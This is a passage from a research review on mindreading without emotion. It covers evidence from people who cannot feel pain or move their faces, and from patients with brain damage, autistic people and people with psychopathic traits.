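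Danziger and colleagues scanned people with the condition for a second study in 2009 and found that their insula and cingulate cortex still responded to other people's pain. According to Newton's *Walking a fine line* (2013), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, responded more strongly in patients who were more empathic. The healthy volunteers showed no such link. Danziger's team took this as a sign that people who can't draw on their own pain put more effort into imagining the other person's point of view.

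These results refute the claim that people must have felt a sensation to recognise it in someone else, but not the claim that they need emotion to do so. Gerrans notes that people who can't feel pain have intact circuits for emotion and are distressed by pictures of injuries. They have presumably felt fear, sadness and humiliation, and may draw on those experiences to recognise pain in others. People who feel neither pain nor distress would be a better test, but Danziger's patients could feel distress.

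### People who cannot make facial expressions

Moebius syndrome is a rare condition, present from birth, that paralyses most or all of the face and usually limits eye movements. If people recognise expressions by copying them, as the experiments with pens and Botox suggest they sometimes do, people with Moebius syndrome should be bad at recognising them.

Some people with facial paralysis from Möbius syndrome are impaired at recognizing facial expressions, and some aren't. Gentry's *Constructing Embodied Emotion with Language* compares the results of studies by James Giannini and colleagues (1984), Andrew Calder and colleagues (2000), Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto (2010), and Ylenia Nicolini and colleagues (2019). *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* (Bate, Cook and colleagues, 2013) and *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require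 motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) also address the question.

| Study | People with the syndrome | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giannini and colleagues | 1 | Tell from gamblers' faces which of three jackpots they were playing for | Could not do it, though about 300 other people could |
| Calder and colleagues | 3 | Choose the right emotion word for 60 faces | Average of 47.7 correct, against 50.4 for other people |
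| Bogart and Matsumoto | 37 | Choose the right emotion word for 42 faces | Average score of 73.7, against 75.4 |
| Bate and colleagues | 6 | Three tests with emotion words to choose from | Five had an abnormally low score on at least one test |
| Nicolini and colleagues | A group of children | Pick the face that matches a cartoon character's emotion | Average score of about 2.5, against about 5 |
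| Vannuscorps and colleagues | 11 | Five difficult tests of recognising expressions | Two performed normally on all five |

Bate and colleagues found that five out of six people had trouble recognising expressions, but concluded that their results counted against simulation theory. If recognising an expression required copying it, their volunteers should hardly have managed at all, yet most were only somewhat below average. One woman who couldn't move her face at all recognised all ten happy faces and all ten disgusted faces, but none of the ten angry ones. The man with the most facial movement, who could smile and purse his lips, recognised only two of 20 angry faces on a harder test, where similar people averaged 18. Scores like these are difficult to explain by how well someone's face moves.

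Bate and colleagues suspect that poor vision is the real cause. Four of the six were also impaired at telling faces apart, which doesn't depend on copying expressions, and several had trouble comparing simple shapes or recognising objects. People with impaired eye movements have probably seen faces less well since infancy. The one person who did well on all three expression tests said she had always loved looking at faces.

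Vannuscorps and colleagues set out to find whether anybody with the syndrome could match healthy people on tests hard enough to expose a subtle problem. Their 11 volunteers had to:

- identify expressions that appeared for 150 milliseconds;
- identify expressions that appeared for one second;
- identify faint as well as strong expressions in video clips;
- judge complex states, such as scepticism, from the eyes alone;
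- tell real smiles from fake ones.

The comparison group was 25 highly educated young adults. To count as normal, a person had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the group's average on each of the five tests. Two of the 11 patients met this standard, which is strict. About one healthy person in five would miss it on any one test, so if the tests were unrelated, only about a third of healthy people would meet it on all five.

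Neither of those two had mild paralysis, and one was among the most severely paralysed in the group. When they tried to imitate six basic expressions, they made much the same small movements each time, and healthy people couldn't tell the expressions apart. They also confused the same emotions with each other as healthy people did, which suggests that they weren't using an unusual method to recognise them. Of the other nine, seven did at least as badly at recognising faces or hearing emotion in voices as they did at recognising expressions, so paralysis is probably not the main reason for their difficulties, as with Bate and colleagues' volunteers.

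Gentry prefers an explanation that is more compatible with simulation. Adults with the syndrome did well when researchers gave them a list of emotion words, while Giannini's patient and Nicolini's children had no words to choose from and did badly. Gentry proposes that the words help people draw on their own emotions to make up for the missing facial movements. But the studies differ in too many other ways to support this. Giannini's patient had to guess sums of money, and Nicolini tested children, who have had less time to learn than adults.

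### Does another route to the answer rescue simulation?

Most simulation theorists reply instead that people born with a paralysed face develop another way of recognising expressions. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2022), in *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, looked for signs of this in seven people with Moebius syndrome and seven without. The volunteers saw two pictures of faces, one after the other, and said whether the expressions were identical. Any difference was slight. For example, one face might blend 60 per cent sadness with 40 per cent anger, and the other the reverse. The volunteers did the same with pictures that blended a horse and a cow. During both tasks, 128 scalp sensors recorded their brain activity.

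The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy. But people without the syndrome answered about 170 milliseconds faster for faces than for animals, while people with it answered about 50 milliseconds slower for faces. The difference between their brain responses to faces and to animals also appeared later, at about 180 milliseconds rather than 110. The response to faces involved areas that plan movements in people without the syndrome, but in people with it the response came mostly from areas lower in the brain that deal with the shapes of faces.

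*Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions* (Quettier, Maffei and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same recordings and found that activity in movement and visual areas was less closely linked in the people with Moebius syndrome when they looked at faces. This adds little. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which group will score lower. The groups also differed in the same direction for animals, though not significantly, and the researchers acknowledge that seven people per group are too few to show that the effect is specific to faces.

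If Sessa and colleagues are right that most people simulate expressions and that people with Moebius syndrome have learned to do without, then simulation is common but not necessary. The slower responses may well matter in a fast conversation, but a delay of less than a tenth of a second is unlikely to matter for a bystander who has a couple of seconds to judge the driver.

Compensation is a bigger problem for applying these results to people who lose an ability as adults. A person born with a paralysed face has had decades to find another method, unlike a patient who had a stroke last year. Compensation also makes the developmental possibility from the start of this report less likely, at least for facial movement. If children had to copy expressions to learn what they mean, nobody with severe Moebius syndrome should reach the level of healthy adults.

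People with Moebius syndrome get angry and frightened like everybody else, so this evidence doesn't show that people can manage without emotions. Those with the syndrome lack one proposed way of catching another person's feeling, but they could be catching it in some other way.

### Beliefs and intentions after brain damage

All these tests concern what someone feels. Fewer researchers have asked whether patients with impaired emotions can still work out what someone believes or is trying to do.

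In 2015 Robert Spunt and colleagues gave a false-belief task to two people whose amygdala had been destroyed on both sides. They read short stories in a scanner and answered questions, some about a character's mistaken belief. The researchers compared them with 480 healthy adults and found nothing unusual in their answers or in the activity of the brain areas people use for such questions. A second session gave the same result. A bystander with this damage should therefore be able to work out that the driver wrongly blames the cyclist for the scrape.

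But few simulation theorists would have predicted a failure here, since a person doesn't need to feel fear to follow a story about a mistaken belief. The timing of the damage may matter too. In 2004 Philip Shaw and colleagues reported that people with early amygdala damage did worse on tests of reasoning about other minds, while people whose damage occurred in adulthood did not. We would expect this pattern if emotion helps people learn mindreading more than it helps them use it, but also if early damage disrupts the development of other parts of the brain.

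Newton describes research by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to connect emotion with thinking and decisions. These patients were impaired at understanding other people's feelings but could still do tasks about other people's beliefs. In another study, patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the mirror system, had low scores for affective empathy but normal scores for cognitive empathy. This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that humans need affective simulation to infer intentions, though the patients' affective empathy was reduced rather than absent.

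A 2010 study by Liane Young and colleagues came closest to the question of intention. Nine patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage judged stories in which somebody tried to harm another person, sometimes without success. In a typical story about a failed attempt, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee because she believes it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. The patients considered failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder, more acceptable than other people did.

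One might conclude that they had misread the intention. More probably, they understood it and did not react to it. The stories told them what the woman believed, so they had little to work out, and patients with similar damage pass tests of reasoning about beliefs. Young and colleagues gave the same explanation. On their view, these patients can respond emotionally to harm that has happened, but not to something as abstract as an intention. If the driver swung at the cyclist and missed, a patient like this might say that the driver meant to hit the cyclist and that no harm was done. (Psychopathy raises a related question about accidental harm, which a later section takes up.)

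But the stories stated the intention, so the experiment can't show whether the patients could have inferred it themselves. Such injuries are also rarely confined to one brain area, and their size doesn't reliably predict their effects. In a study of head injuries that Newton cites, low affective empathy was twice as common among patients as among other people, but no more common after severe injuries than after mild ones.

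People with pain asymbolia present the same puzzle. They feel pain but aren't bothered by it, and the condition usually follows damage to the back part of the insula. Gerrans quotes a report on six such patients who did not pull away from painful stimuli or react to threatening gestures. Five of them also ignored spoken threats. Perhaps they couldn't tell that a raised fist meant somebody intended to hit them, or perhaps they could tell and didn't mind, as they didn't mind the pain. Their lack of reaction fits both explanations, so the way to distinguish them is to ask the patients what the person with the raised fist is about to do.

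## Studies of autistic people

Psychologists first tested mindreading in autism by asking children what somebody would do next. Autism is a developmental condition marked by differences in social communication, intense interests and repetitive behaviour. It isn't a lack of emotion or of concern for others, so studies of autistic people can't show how well someone without emotions would judge intentions. The studies are relevant here because some autistic people have trouble identifying their own emotions and some have trouble working out what others think, and the two difficulties don't always occur together.

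### Sally's marble

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, acted out a scene for each child with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. To pass this false-belief task, the child has to point to the basket, where Sally still thinks the marble is.

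| Group | Children | Average age | Average verbal age | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autistic | 20 | Almost 12 | About 5½ | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | Almost 11 | Almost 3 | 12 (86%) |
| Neither | 27 | About 4½ | Not tested | 23 (85%) |

Every child could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so they had all followed the story. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues argued that a general learning difficulty couldn't explain the result, because the autistic children had better vocabularies on average than the children with Down's syndrome. They concluded that most autistic children had a specific problem with understanding other people's beliefs.

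According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theory-theorists took this as evidence for a mindreading module that can be impaired while the rest of the mind works normally. But a fifth of the autistic children had passed the test. *The autistic child's theory of mind* (1989) gave autistic children who could pass such a test a harder one, which asked what one person thinks another person thinks, and found them severely impaired. It suggested that autistic children do acquire a theory of mind, but later than other children.

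Simulation theorists had a different explanation. To predict where Sally will look, a simulating child has to pretend not to have seen Anne move the marble. Autistic children tend to engage in less pretend play than other children, so the difficulty might be with imagination. Studies from the early 1990s, in which a child photographs an object that somebody then moves, fit both views. Autistic children usually know that the photograph will still show the object in its old place. Theory-theorists can take this as evidence that autistic children understand outdated pictures but not outdated beliefs, while simulation theorists can reply that the task doesn't require imagining another person's perspective.

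A later version of the simulation account attributed autistic people's difficulties with mindreading to problems with mirroring. In 2006 Mirella Dapretto and colleagues scanned 10 autistic children as they watched and copied facial expressions, and found no activity in part of the inferior frontal gyrus that was active in other children. *Investigating Mirror System (MS) Activity in Adults with ASD* (2018) measured mirror system activity while people inferred what others intended. People with more autistic traits had less mirror activity in the right side of the brain, but this wasn't associated with worse mindreading. Lower activity in the left side was associated with worse mindreading. So mirroring may be involved in mindreading, but this study gives little reason to think it explains autistic people's difficulties.

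### How well the deficit has held up

Both explanations assume that autistic people have a deficit. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) argues that the evidence for this deficit is poor. Many autistic people pass these tests, and many other children fail them, including deaf children, blind children and children with language impairments. Nobody thinks that deaf children lack emotions, so failing a false-belief task is poor evidence that a person lacks them.

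Language probably explains many of the failures. According to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, comprehension of spoken language predicts nearly half the variation in false-belief scores, and vocabulary predicts the scores better than an autism diagnosis does. The 1985 study tried to rule language out with a vocabulary test, but that doesn't show whether a child can follow the grammar of a question about what someone will do.

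Several early findings have also failed to replicate. In a 1986 study, children arranged four pictures into a story. In one story, a boy takes a girl's teddy bear while she smells a flower, and she turns round to find it gone. Autistic children did much worse than others on stories like this, with a difference of 1.71 standard deviations. Four other teams repeated the study, and their combined difference was only 0.04 standard deviations. Even in the original study, autistic children did as well as others on a story in which a girl grabs a boy's ice cream while he stretches to keep it away from her. The researchers classed that story as being about behaviour, but it is hard to follow without some idea of what each child is trying to do.

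Gernsbacher and Yergeau sometimes overstate their case, however. They combined more than a dozen replications of another test, Strange Stories, in which people explain why a character told a lie or a joke. Autistic people scored 0.23 standard deviations lower. Gernsbacher and Yergeau treat this as no reliable difference because their 99.9 per cent interval, from −0.48 to 0.02, includes zero. But the conventional 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.38 to −0.08, which excludes zero. Autistic people probably do score lower on this test, although the difference is far smaller than the 1.70 in the first studies.

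Brain scans show a similar pattern. An early study of 10 autistic adults found reduced activity in areas used for mindreading when they watched animated triangles that seemed to tease or trick each other. Moessnang, Baumeister and colleagues (2020), in *Social brain activation during mentalizing in a large autism cohort*, repeated the test with 205 autistic and 189 non-autistic people aged 6 to 30. The two groups didn't differ reliably in brain activity or in accuracy, which was 81 per cent for autistic people and 83 per cent for the others. The task was easy, though, because the volunteers only had to say whether the triangles were moving at random, pursuing a simple goal or trying to affect each other's thoughts, not what those thoughts were.

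Gernsbacher and Yergeau list 19 studies in which autistic people understood others' intentions, goals or desires well. In a common test for young children, an adult tries and fails to do something, and researchers watch whether the child does what the adult was trying to do. One of the studies found that autistic schoolchildren used the obstacles in a person's way and the person's emotional expressions to infer the intention, much as other children did. Gernsbacher and Yergeau chose these studies to support their argument, so the list doesn't show how many others found a difficulty. But it is enough to refute the idea that autistic people in general can't read intentions.

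### Passing by another route

Some researchers suspect that autistic people who pass these tests have compensated by working out with effort what other people see at once. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find this implausible because autistic people have more difficulty with communication on average, and so seem unlikely to be the ones who solve the tests through language. But the autistic people who pass tend to have better language than those who fail, as one would expect if language helped them compensate.

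Better evidence comes from tests that don't ask a question. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues showed a film version of the false-belief task to adults with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people without language delay. The participants answered ordinary false-belief questions correctly, but unlike other adults, they didn't look in advance at the place where the character would wrongly search. Researchers have since struggled to replicate results from such tests, even with non-autistic people.

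In research by Lucy Livingston and colleagues, autistic adults described compensating through strategies such as learning rules for conversation and planning what to say, and many found the effort exhausting. Livingston's team also studied autistic adolescents who had good social skills despite poor scores on a mindreading test. These adolescents tended to have higher IQs and more anxiety than those with poorer social skills. In *Intact but Protracted Facial and Prosodic Emotion Recognition Among Autistic Adults* (2025), Jertberg, Begeer and colleagues found that autistic adults recognised emotions from faces and voices accurately but more slowly, which would also fit a more effortful method of recognising them.

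If this is right, compensation is a real-life example of mindreading by theory. Like the bystander with a rule about paintwork, someone who has never understood other people intuitively can still work out what others want, though more slowly.

### Alexithymia and other people's faces

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether autistic people have trouble recognising emotions in faces, because about as many studies find a difficulty as don't. The alexithymia hypothesis, developed mainly by Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook, could explain these mixed results. About half of autistic people have a high level of alexithymia, or difficulty identifying their own emotions, compared with about 5 per cent of the general population. If alexithymia causes the difficulty with faces, a study's result will depend on how many of its autistic volunteers have it.

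In *Alexithymia, not autism, predicts poor recognition of emotional facial expressions*, Cook, Brewer and colleagues (2013) tested 16 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults with similar levels of alexithymia. The volunteers saw faces that blended disgust with anger, or surprise with fear, in different proportions, and chose between the two emotions. The two groups were equally precise, but people with more alexithymia were less precise, with correlations of 0.52 for disgust and anger and 0.39 for surprise and fear. The correlations with autistic traits were 0.30 and 0.10, and neither was significant.

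In a second experiment, the same people only had to say whether two faces were identical. Alexithymia made no difference to how well they could spot a change in expression. So people with alexithymia seem to see expressions as well as others do but have trouble identifying the emotion.

Larger studies of adults have found much the same. Gehdu, Tsantani and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition of facial expressions in autism*, compared 66 autistic adults with 66 non-autistic adults. The 20 autistic people with low alexithymia recognised expressions as well as the non-autistic group, while the 46 with high alexithymia recognised fewer. This was true with or without a surgical mask covering the lower half of each face. Ola and Gullon-Scott (2020), in *Facial emotion recognition in autistic adult females correlates with alexithymia, not autism*, found that alexithymia, but not autistic features,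 predicted accuracy among 83 autistic women.

Alexithymia also seems to matter for shared feeling. Cook and colleagues cite a 2010 scanning study in which alexithymia, but not autism, predicted how strongly the anterior insula responded to another person's pain. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) describes several studies in which autistic people showed as much empathy as others once researchers accounted for alexithymia, though not every study has found this.

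Two results count against the hypothesis. Keating, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Differences Between Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults in the Recognition of Anger*, found that autistic adults had more trouble recognising anger from facial movement, even after allowing for alexithymia. This weakens the hypothesis for the roadside case, which involves anger on a moving face. Moraitopoulou, Pickard and colleagues (2024), in *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, tested 184 adolescents, 75 of them autistic. Difficulty recognising emotions was associated with autistic traits, and alexithymia didn't account for it. But parents filled in the alexithymia questionnaire, and a parent may not know whether a teenager can tell anger from anxiety. The hypothesis therefore looks fairly secure for adults looking at photographs, but much less so for teenagers or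 moving faces.

### Feelings and thoughts come apart

Researchers can use the hypothesis to ask whether people who struggle to identify their own emotions also struggle to read thoughts and intentions. In *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) gave two tests to 19 autistic and 23 non-autistic adults. In the first, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, participants chose words to describe photographs of people's eyes. In the second, they watched a 15-minute film of four people socialising and answered questions about what the characters were thinking or feeling and why they acted as they did. The table groups the participants in two ways.

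| | Eyes test (out of 36) | Film test (out of 45) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autistic | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Non-autistic | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Severe alexithymia | 24.7 | 34.7 |
| No severe alexithymia | 27.4 | 33.2 |

Alexithymia was associated with lower scores on the eyes test but not the film test, while autism was associated with lower scores on the film test but not the eyes test. The most important result for this report is that people who had serious difficulty identifying their own emotions scored 34.7 on the film test, at least as well as others, when following what the characters were trying to do.

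Only 14 people had severe alexithymia, so that number is not very precise. The link between autism and the film test is also less clear than the table suggests. When Oakley and colleagues used questionnaire scores instead of groups, neither autistic traits nor alexithymia predicted overall film scores. Autistic traits did predict scores in a follow-up analysis that left out the questions about feelings, but only just. Still, Pisani, Murphy and colleagues reached a similar view in their 2021 review, *The relationship between alexithymia and theory of mind*. According to Moraitopoulou and colleagues, the review found no reliable link between alexithymia and mindreading on tests that don't involve emotion.

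This fits Goldman's account, in which Lisa has to recognise the disgust she catches from John before she can attribute it to him. Someone with alexithymia might feel the disgust without recognising it. They should then have trouble reading the emotion on John's face but not inferring his beliefs or plans, which they can do without identifying a feeling.

A theory-theorist can explain the same results, however. Someone with a vague concept of anger will have trouble applying it both to themselves and to other people. The same poor theory would then cause both difficulties, rather than difficulty with one's own emotions causing difficulty with other people's.

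Two studies from 2026 suggest that both explanations may be right, because non-autistic people may rely more on themselves as a model and autistic people more on knowledge. In *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, non-autistic adults who could tell their own emotions apart were better at recognising other people's. Among autistic adults, a precise understanding of emotion concepts helped instead. *Mismatching Expressions* found that non-autistic people whose own facial expressions varied more from one attempt to the next were worse at recognising emotions, and this explained 42 per cent of the differences among them. Among autistic people, IQ predicted how well they recognised emotions, but nothing about their own expressions did. These are correlations, and neither study shows that anybody was simulating, but one would expect this pattern if simulation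 were the usual method and theory a workable substitute.

This evidence counts against the idea that reading an intention requires recognising a simulated emotion first. It doesn't show that people can read intentions without having emotions, because people with alexithymia do have emotions, and one they can't name might still influence what they expect somebody else to do.

### Judging an accident

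Understanding an intention in a test may be a different skill from giving it weight in a judgement. In 2011 Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues studied autistic adults who passed ordinary false-belief tasks. The adults read stories about people who caused harm by accident, such as a woman who gives a friend poison that she reasonably believes is sugar. The autistic adults blamed these people more than non-autistic adults did, apparently because they gave more weight to the bad outcome and less to the innocent belief.

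These judgements resemble those of the patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage who were unusually lenient about failed attempts to cause harm. Both groups seem to have judged more by what happened than by what the person meant. As in the study of those patients, the stories stated what the woman believed, so the autistic adults' harsher judgements don't show that they failed to infer it. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013) later reported brain scans of 31 autistic adults who had shown difficulties with moral judgement in the same laboratory's earlier studies. Their brains responded to stories about false beliefs in the same way as those of 462 non-autistic people.

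The difficulty may not be general either. In another study on Gernsbacher and Yergeau's list, autistic adults distinguished between intentional and unintentional actions more sharply than non-autistic adults did. And if a strong reaction to the friend's death was what made Moran's volunteers harsh, then emotion was getting in the way of their judgement. (Direct comparisons with psychopathic traits, which also affect judgements of accidents, belong with the research on psychopathy.)

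### Misreading in both directions

Almost all these studies measure how well autistic people understand people who are mostly not autistic. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to understand the other, yet researchers attribute the failure to the autistic person. He called this mutual failure the double empathy problem.

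There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles around to act out states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying what the autistic adults had acted out. *Mismatching Expressions* found that autistic and non-autistic people also move their faces differently to express the same emotion. If the driver at the roadside is autistic, a non-autistic bystander could easily mistake the driver's alarm for anger. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* (2020) suggests that autistic people's apparent deficits may apply only to understanding non-autistic people.

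That stronger claim predicts that autistic people should understand each other well. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. But there were only nine chains. In 2025 Crompton and colleagues reported a much larger version with 311 people, in which the mixed chains did as well as the others. Non-autistic people preferred dealing with other non-autistic people, but autistic people preferred learning from non-autistic people.

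The 2025 result is strong evidence against the idea that mixed pairs generally communicate worse. It does little to weaken the narrower point about misreading, because retelling a story depends on memory and clear speech and hardly requires working out what another person is feeling or planning. It also confirms that autistic people can pass on information as well as anyone else, which would be surprising if they lacked a theory of mind.

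Simulation and a theory of minds learned from experience could both explain the double empathy problem. Using one's own mind as a model works only when the other mind is similar, so autistic and non-autistic people should each have trouble reading the other. A learned theory would have the same weakness, because non-autistic people have mostly learned about minds from other non-autistic people, and their generalisations about what a flat voice or an averted gaze means may be wrong for autistic people.

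The two explanations make different predictions. If people simulate, each group should misread the other about equally, and familiarity should help only a little. If they apply a learned theory, autistic people should have an advantage, since most of them have spent their lives among non-autistic people and have had far more practice reading them than non-autistic people have had reading autistic people. Non-autistic people who grew up with an autistic brother or sister should also be better than others at reading autistic strangers. Crompton's chains can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a study could if it scored how well each group inferred the other's actual intentions and recorded how much contact its members had had with the other group.

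## Studies of people with psychopathy

People with psychopathy are a better test than autistic people of how well someone can read intentions when their emotional response to others is weak. They respond less than most people do to other people's fear and sadness. They also have a reputation for manipulation, which would seem to require knowing what their victims think and want. If both claims are accurate, it is hard to maintain that humans need shared feeling to read intentions. The weaker response to fear and sadness is well supported, but the talent for manipulation has been harder to establish.

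### Measuring psychopathy inside and outside prison

The standard instrument in prisons is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads their file and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, covering charm, shallow emotion, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and criminal behaviour. In the United States, a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, estimate that 15 to 25 per cent of adult prisoners score that high, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population.

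Outside prison, researchers mostly use questionnaires, with items such as "Most people are wimps", and treat psychopathy as a set of traits that everyone has to some degree. If 1 per cent of people have psychopathy, a sample of 110 volunteers would include about one person who has it. A community study therefore mostly compares fairly kind people with somewhat less kind people.

Prison studies include the severe cases, but many prisoners grew up with poverty or abuse, which can also affect how well people understand others. These studies also exclude people who were never caught, who may include the most skilled manipulators.

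Psychologists don't diagnose psychopathy in children. They measure callous-unemotional traits instead, such as a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings.

### Early studies that found no deficit

In 1996 James Blair and colleagues tested how well 25 offenders with psychopathy and 25 without it could work out what characters in short stories were thinking. In 2003 Richell and colleagues gave 19 offenders with psychopathy and 18 comparison volunteers the same kind of eyes test that Oakley's team later used with autistic adults. Neither team found that the participants with psychopathy did worse.

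Blair argued in 2005 that empathy consists of three partly separate systems, which deal with understanding minds, copying movements and responding to emotions. On this view, psychopathy mainly affects the emotional system, and autism mainly affects the other two.

This predicts a double dissociation, in which one group does badly on the first task but not the second, and another group does the reverse. A difference in difficulty between the tasks could not by itself explain this pattern.

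### Comparing psychopathy with autism

In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Alice Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. The boys rated how strongly they would feel various emotions in situations the researchers described, and how much they would care about the results of hurting another boy. They also answered questions about a boy who hides chocolate from a girl, not knowing that she is watching through the window. Finally, they described cartoons in which triangles seemed to trick or persuade each other.

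| | Psychopathic tendencies | Conduct problems only | Autistic | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of boys | 21 | 23 | 21 | 31 |
| Fear they would feel (out of 4) | 2.28 | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Chocolate story (out of 14) | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| Triangles' intentions (out of 20) | 12.26 | 13.16 | 11.19 | 13.75 |

The results on emotion are fairly clear. Boys with psychopathic tendencies expected to feel less fear than comparison boys did. They also said they would care less if hurting someone to get something made the victim feel bad. Boys with conduct problems but few callous traits didn't differ reliably from the comparison group, so conduct problems alone don't explain the difference.

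The results on mindreading are weaker. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on the chocolate story, but nearly everyone else did too, so the test was too easy to show that the groups were equally good at mindreading. On the triangles, boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 1.5 points below the comparison boys, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. This is a medium-sized difference, which a study with groups this small could easily fail to detect. Their average was closer to that of the autistic boys than to that of the comparison boys.

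In *Dissecting empathy* (2013), Lockwood, Bird and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 110 adults with an average age of 22. The volunteers described similar triangle cartoons and rated how emotional faces made them feel. The table shows how their scores correlated with psychopathic and autistic traits.

| | Sharing the feeling in a face | Describing the triangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathic traits | −0.26 | −0.05 |
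| Autistic traits | −0.10 | −0.21 |

Only −0.26 and −0.21 are statistically significant, and alexithymia didn't account for either. With 110 people, the difference between the two numbers in each column is too small to rule out chance, so the results don't establish a double dissociation, even though they look like one. The two tasks also correlated at 0.40, so people who felt more when they looked at faces tended to describe the triangles better. A simulation theorist would expect that, but some volunteers may also just have tried harder at both tasks.

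### A small deficit that small studies miss

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies covering 7,463 people. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse at mindreading, with a correlation of −0.126. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half for psychopathic traits has about a 46 per cent chance of being in the upper half for mindreading, instead of 50 per cent. Mindreading difficulties are linked about twice as strongly to depression as to psychopathic traits, and about four times as strongly to schizophrenia.

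A study needs about 388 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as −0.126. The typical study had only about a 22 per cent chance. Blair and Richell would therefore probably have found no difference even if psychopathy slightly impairs mindreading. Small samples may also explain why Chang and colleagues, reviewing much of the same research two years earlier, concluded that people with psychopathy understand others' thoughts normally. They considered the studies one at a time, and most were too small to show a slight deficit.

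Song and colleagues found about the same deficit on tests about thoughts and beliefs (−0.146) as on tests about feelings (−0.118). This counts against Blair's view that psychopathy spares the understanding of thoughts. It is also a problem for affective simulation, because if people infer others' mental states by re-creating feelings, those with blunted feelings should have more trouble with tests about feelings than with tests about thoughts. However, Song and colleagues left out tests of naming basic facial expressions, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that people with more psychopathic traits do worse on those.

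The deficit was no larger in the more severe cases. The correlation was −0.107 in prisons and psychiatric institutions, where it wasn't statistically significant, and −0.170 in the community. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if blunted emotion caused the deficit, one would expect a stronger correlation in the institutions. Childhood maltreatment is another possible cause. According to Chang and colleagues, maltreatment is common among persistently antisocial people, and maltreated children are often considerably delayed in learning to infer what others think and feel.

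Song and colleagues also question the reputation of people with psychopathy as skilled manipulators. They suggest that people with psychopathy may rely on assumptions about what others think, and that their flattery can seem exaggerated or insincere. This doubt is reasonable, because a con artist who tries the same story on fifty people needs only one of them to believe it, and the failed attempts get little attention.

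More recent research hasn't settled whether callous people are slightly worse or slightly better at mindreading. In a 2017 study of 55 adults, Gillespie and colleagues used the same 15-minute film of a social evening as Oakley's team. People with more callous and manipulative traits made more mistakes about the characters, especially if they also had more autistic traits. But when Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed the film to 92 adults for *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), meaner people made fewer mistakes, mainly because they read less into what they saw. Most of these volunteers were young women, and their average meanness score was surprisingly high (44, with a top score of 57 in the group). The result would need to be repeated before it could outweigh a meta-analysis of thousands of people.

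### Harder tests

People with psychopathy may have more trouble with complicated tests. In one study that Chang and colleagues describe, adults with psychopathy could tell from a cartoon that one character loved something, but had difficulty telling whether that character loved the same thing as somebody else. In another, callous teenagers did worse than others at judging the feelings of the characters in the 15-minute film.

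Aftermath's *Criminals with psychopathy show impaired cognitive empathy* (2015) describes a similar finding by Michael Brook and David Kosson. Offenders with psychopathy were less accurate than other offenders at judging people's emotions from lifelike, changing scenes. Scores on this test generally didn't match results from earlier experiments that used a single picture of a face. Brook and Kosson suggest that people with psychopathy can use the obvious features of a face but have trouble when there is more information to follow.

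Like the film, the roadside scene is lifelike and changing, so these results are more relevant to it than those from the eyes test. But they don't show that the difficulty comes from a lack of feeling. Following a long film takes attention and memory, and Chang and colleagues argue that psychopathy affects how well people handle several kinds of information at once. They also note that the film shows a white, middle-class dinner party, which many prisoners may find unfamiliar.

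### Being able to read minds and being inclined to

In all these tests, participants are told to think about someone else's mind. Without that instruction, a bystander at the roadside may never wonder what the driver intends, even if they are able to work it out.

In 2018 Lindsey Drayton and colleagues gave prisoners the dot-counting task that Rodriguez's team used. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits did as well as the others at saying how many dots the figure could see. When asked how many dots they could see themselves, they slowed down less than the others did if the figure had a different view. They seemed able to take the figure's point of view but less likely to do so when the task didn't require it. According to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018), this smaller slowdown was also associated with more assault charges.

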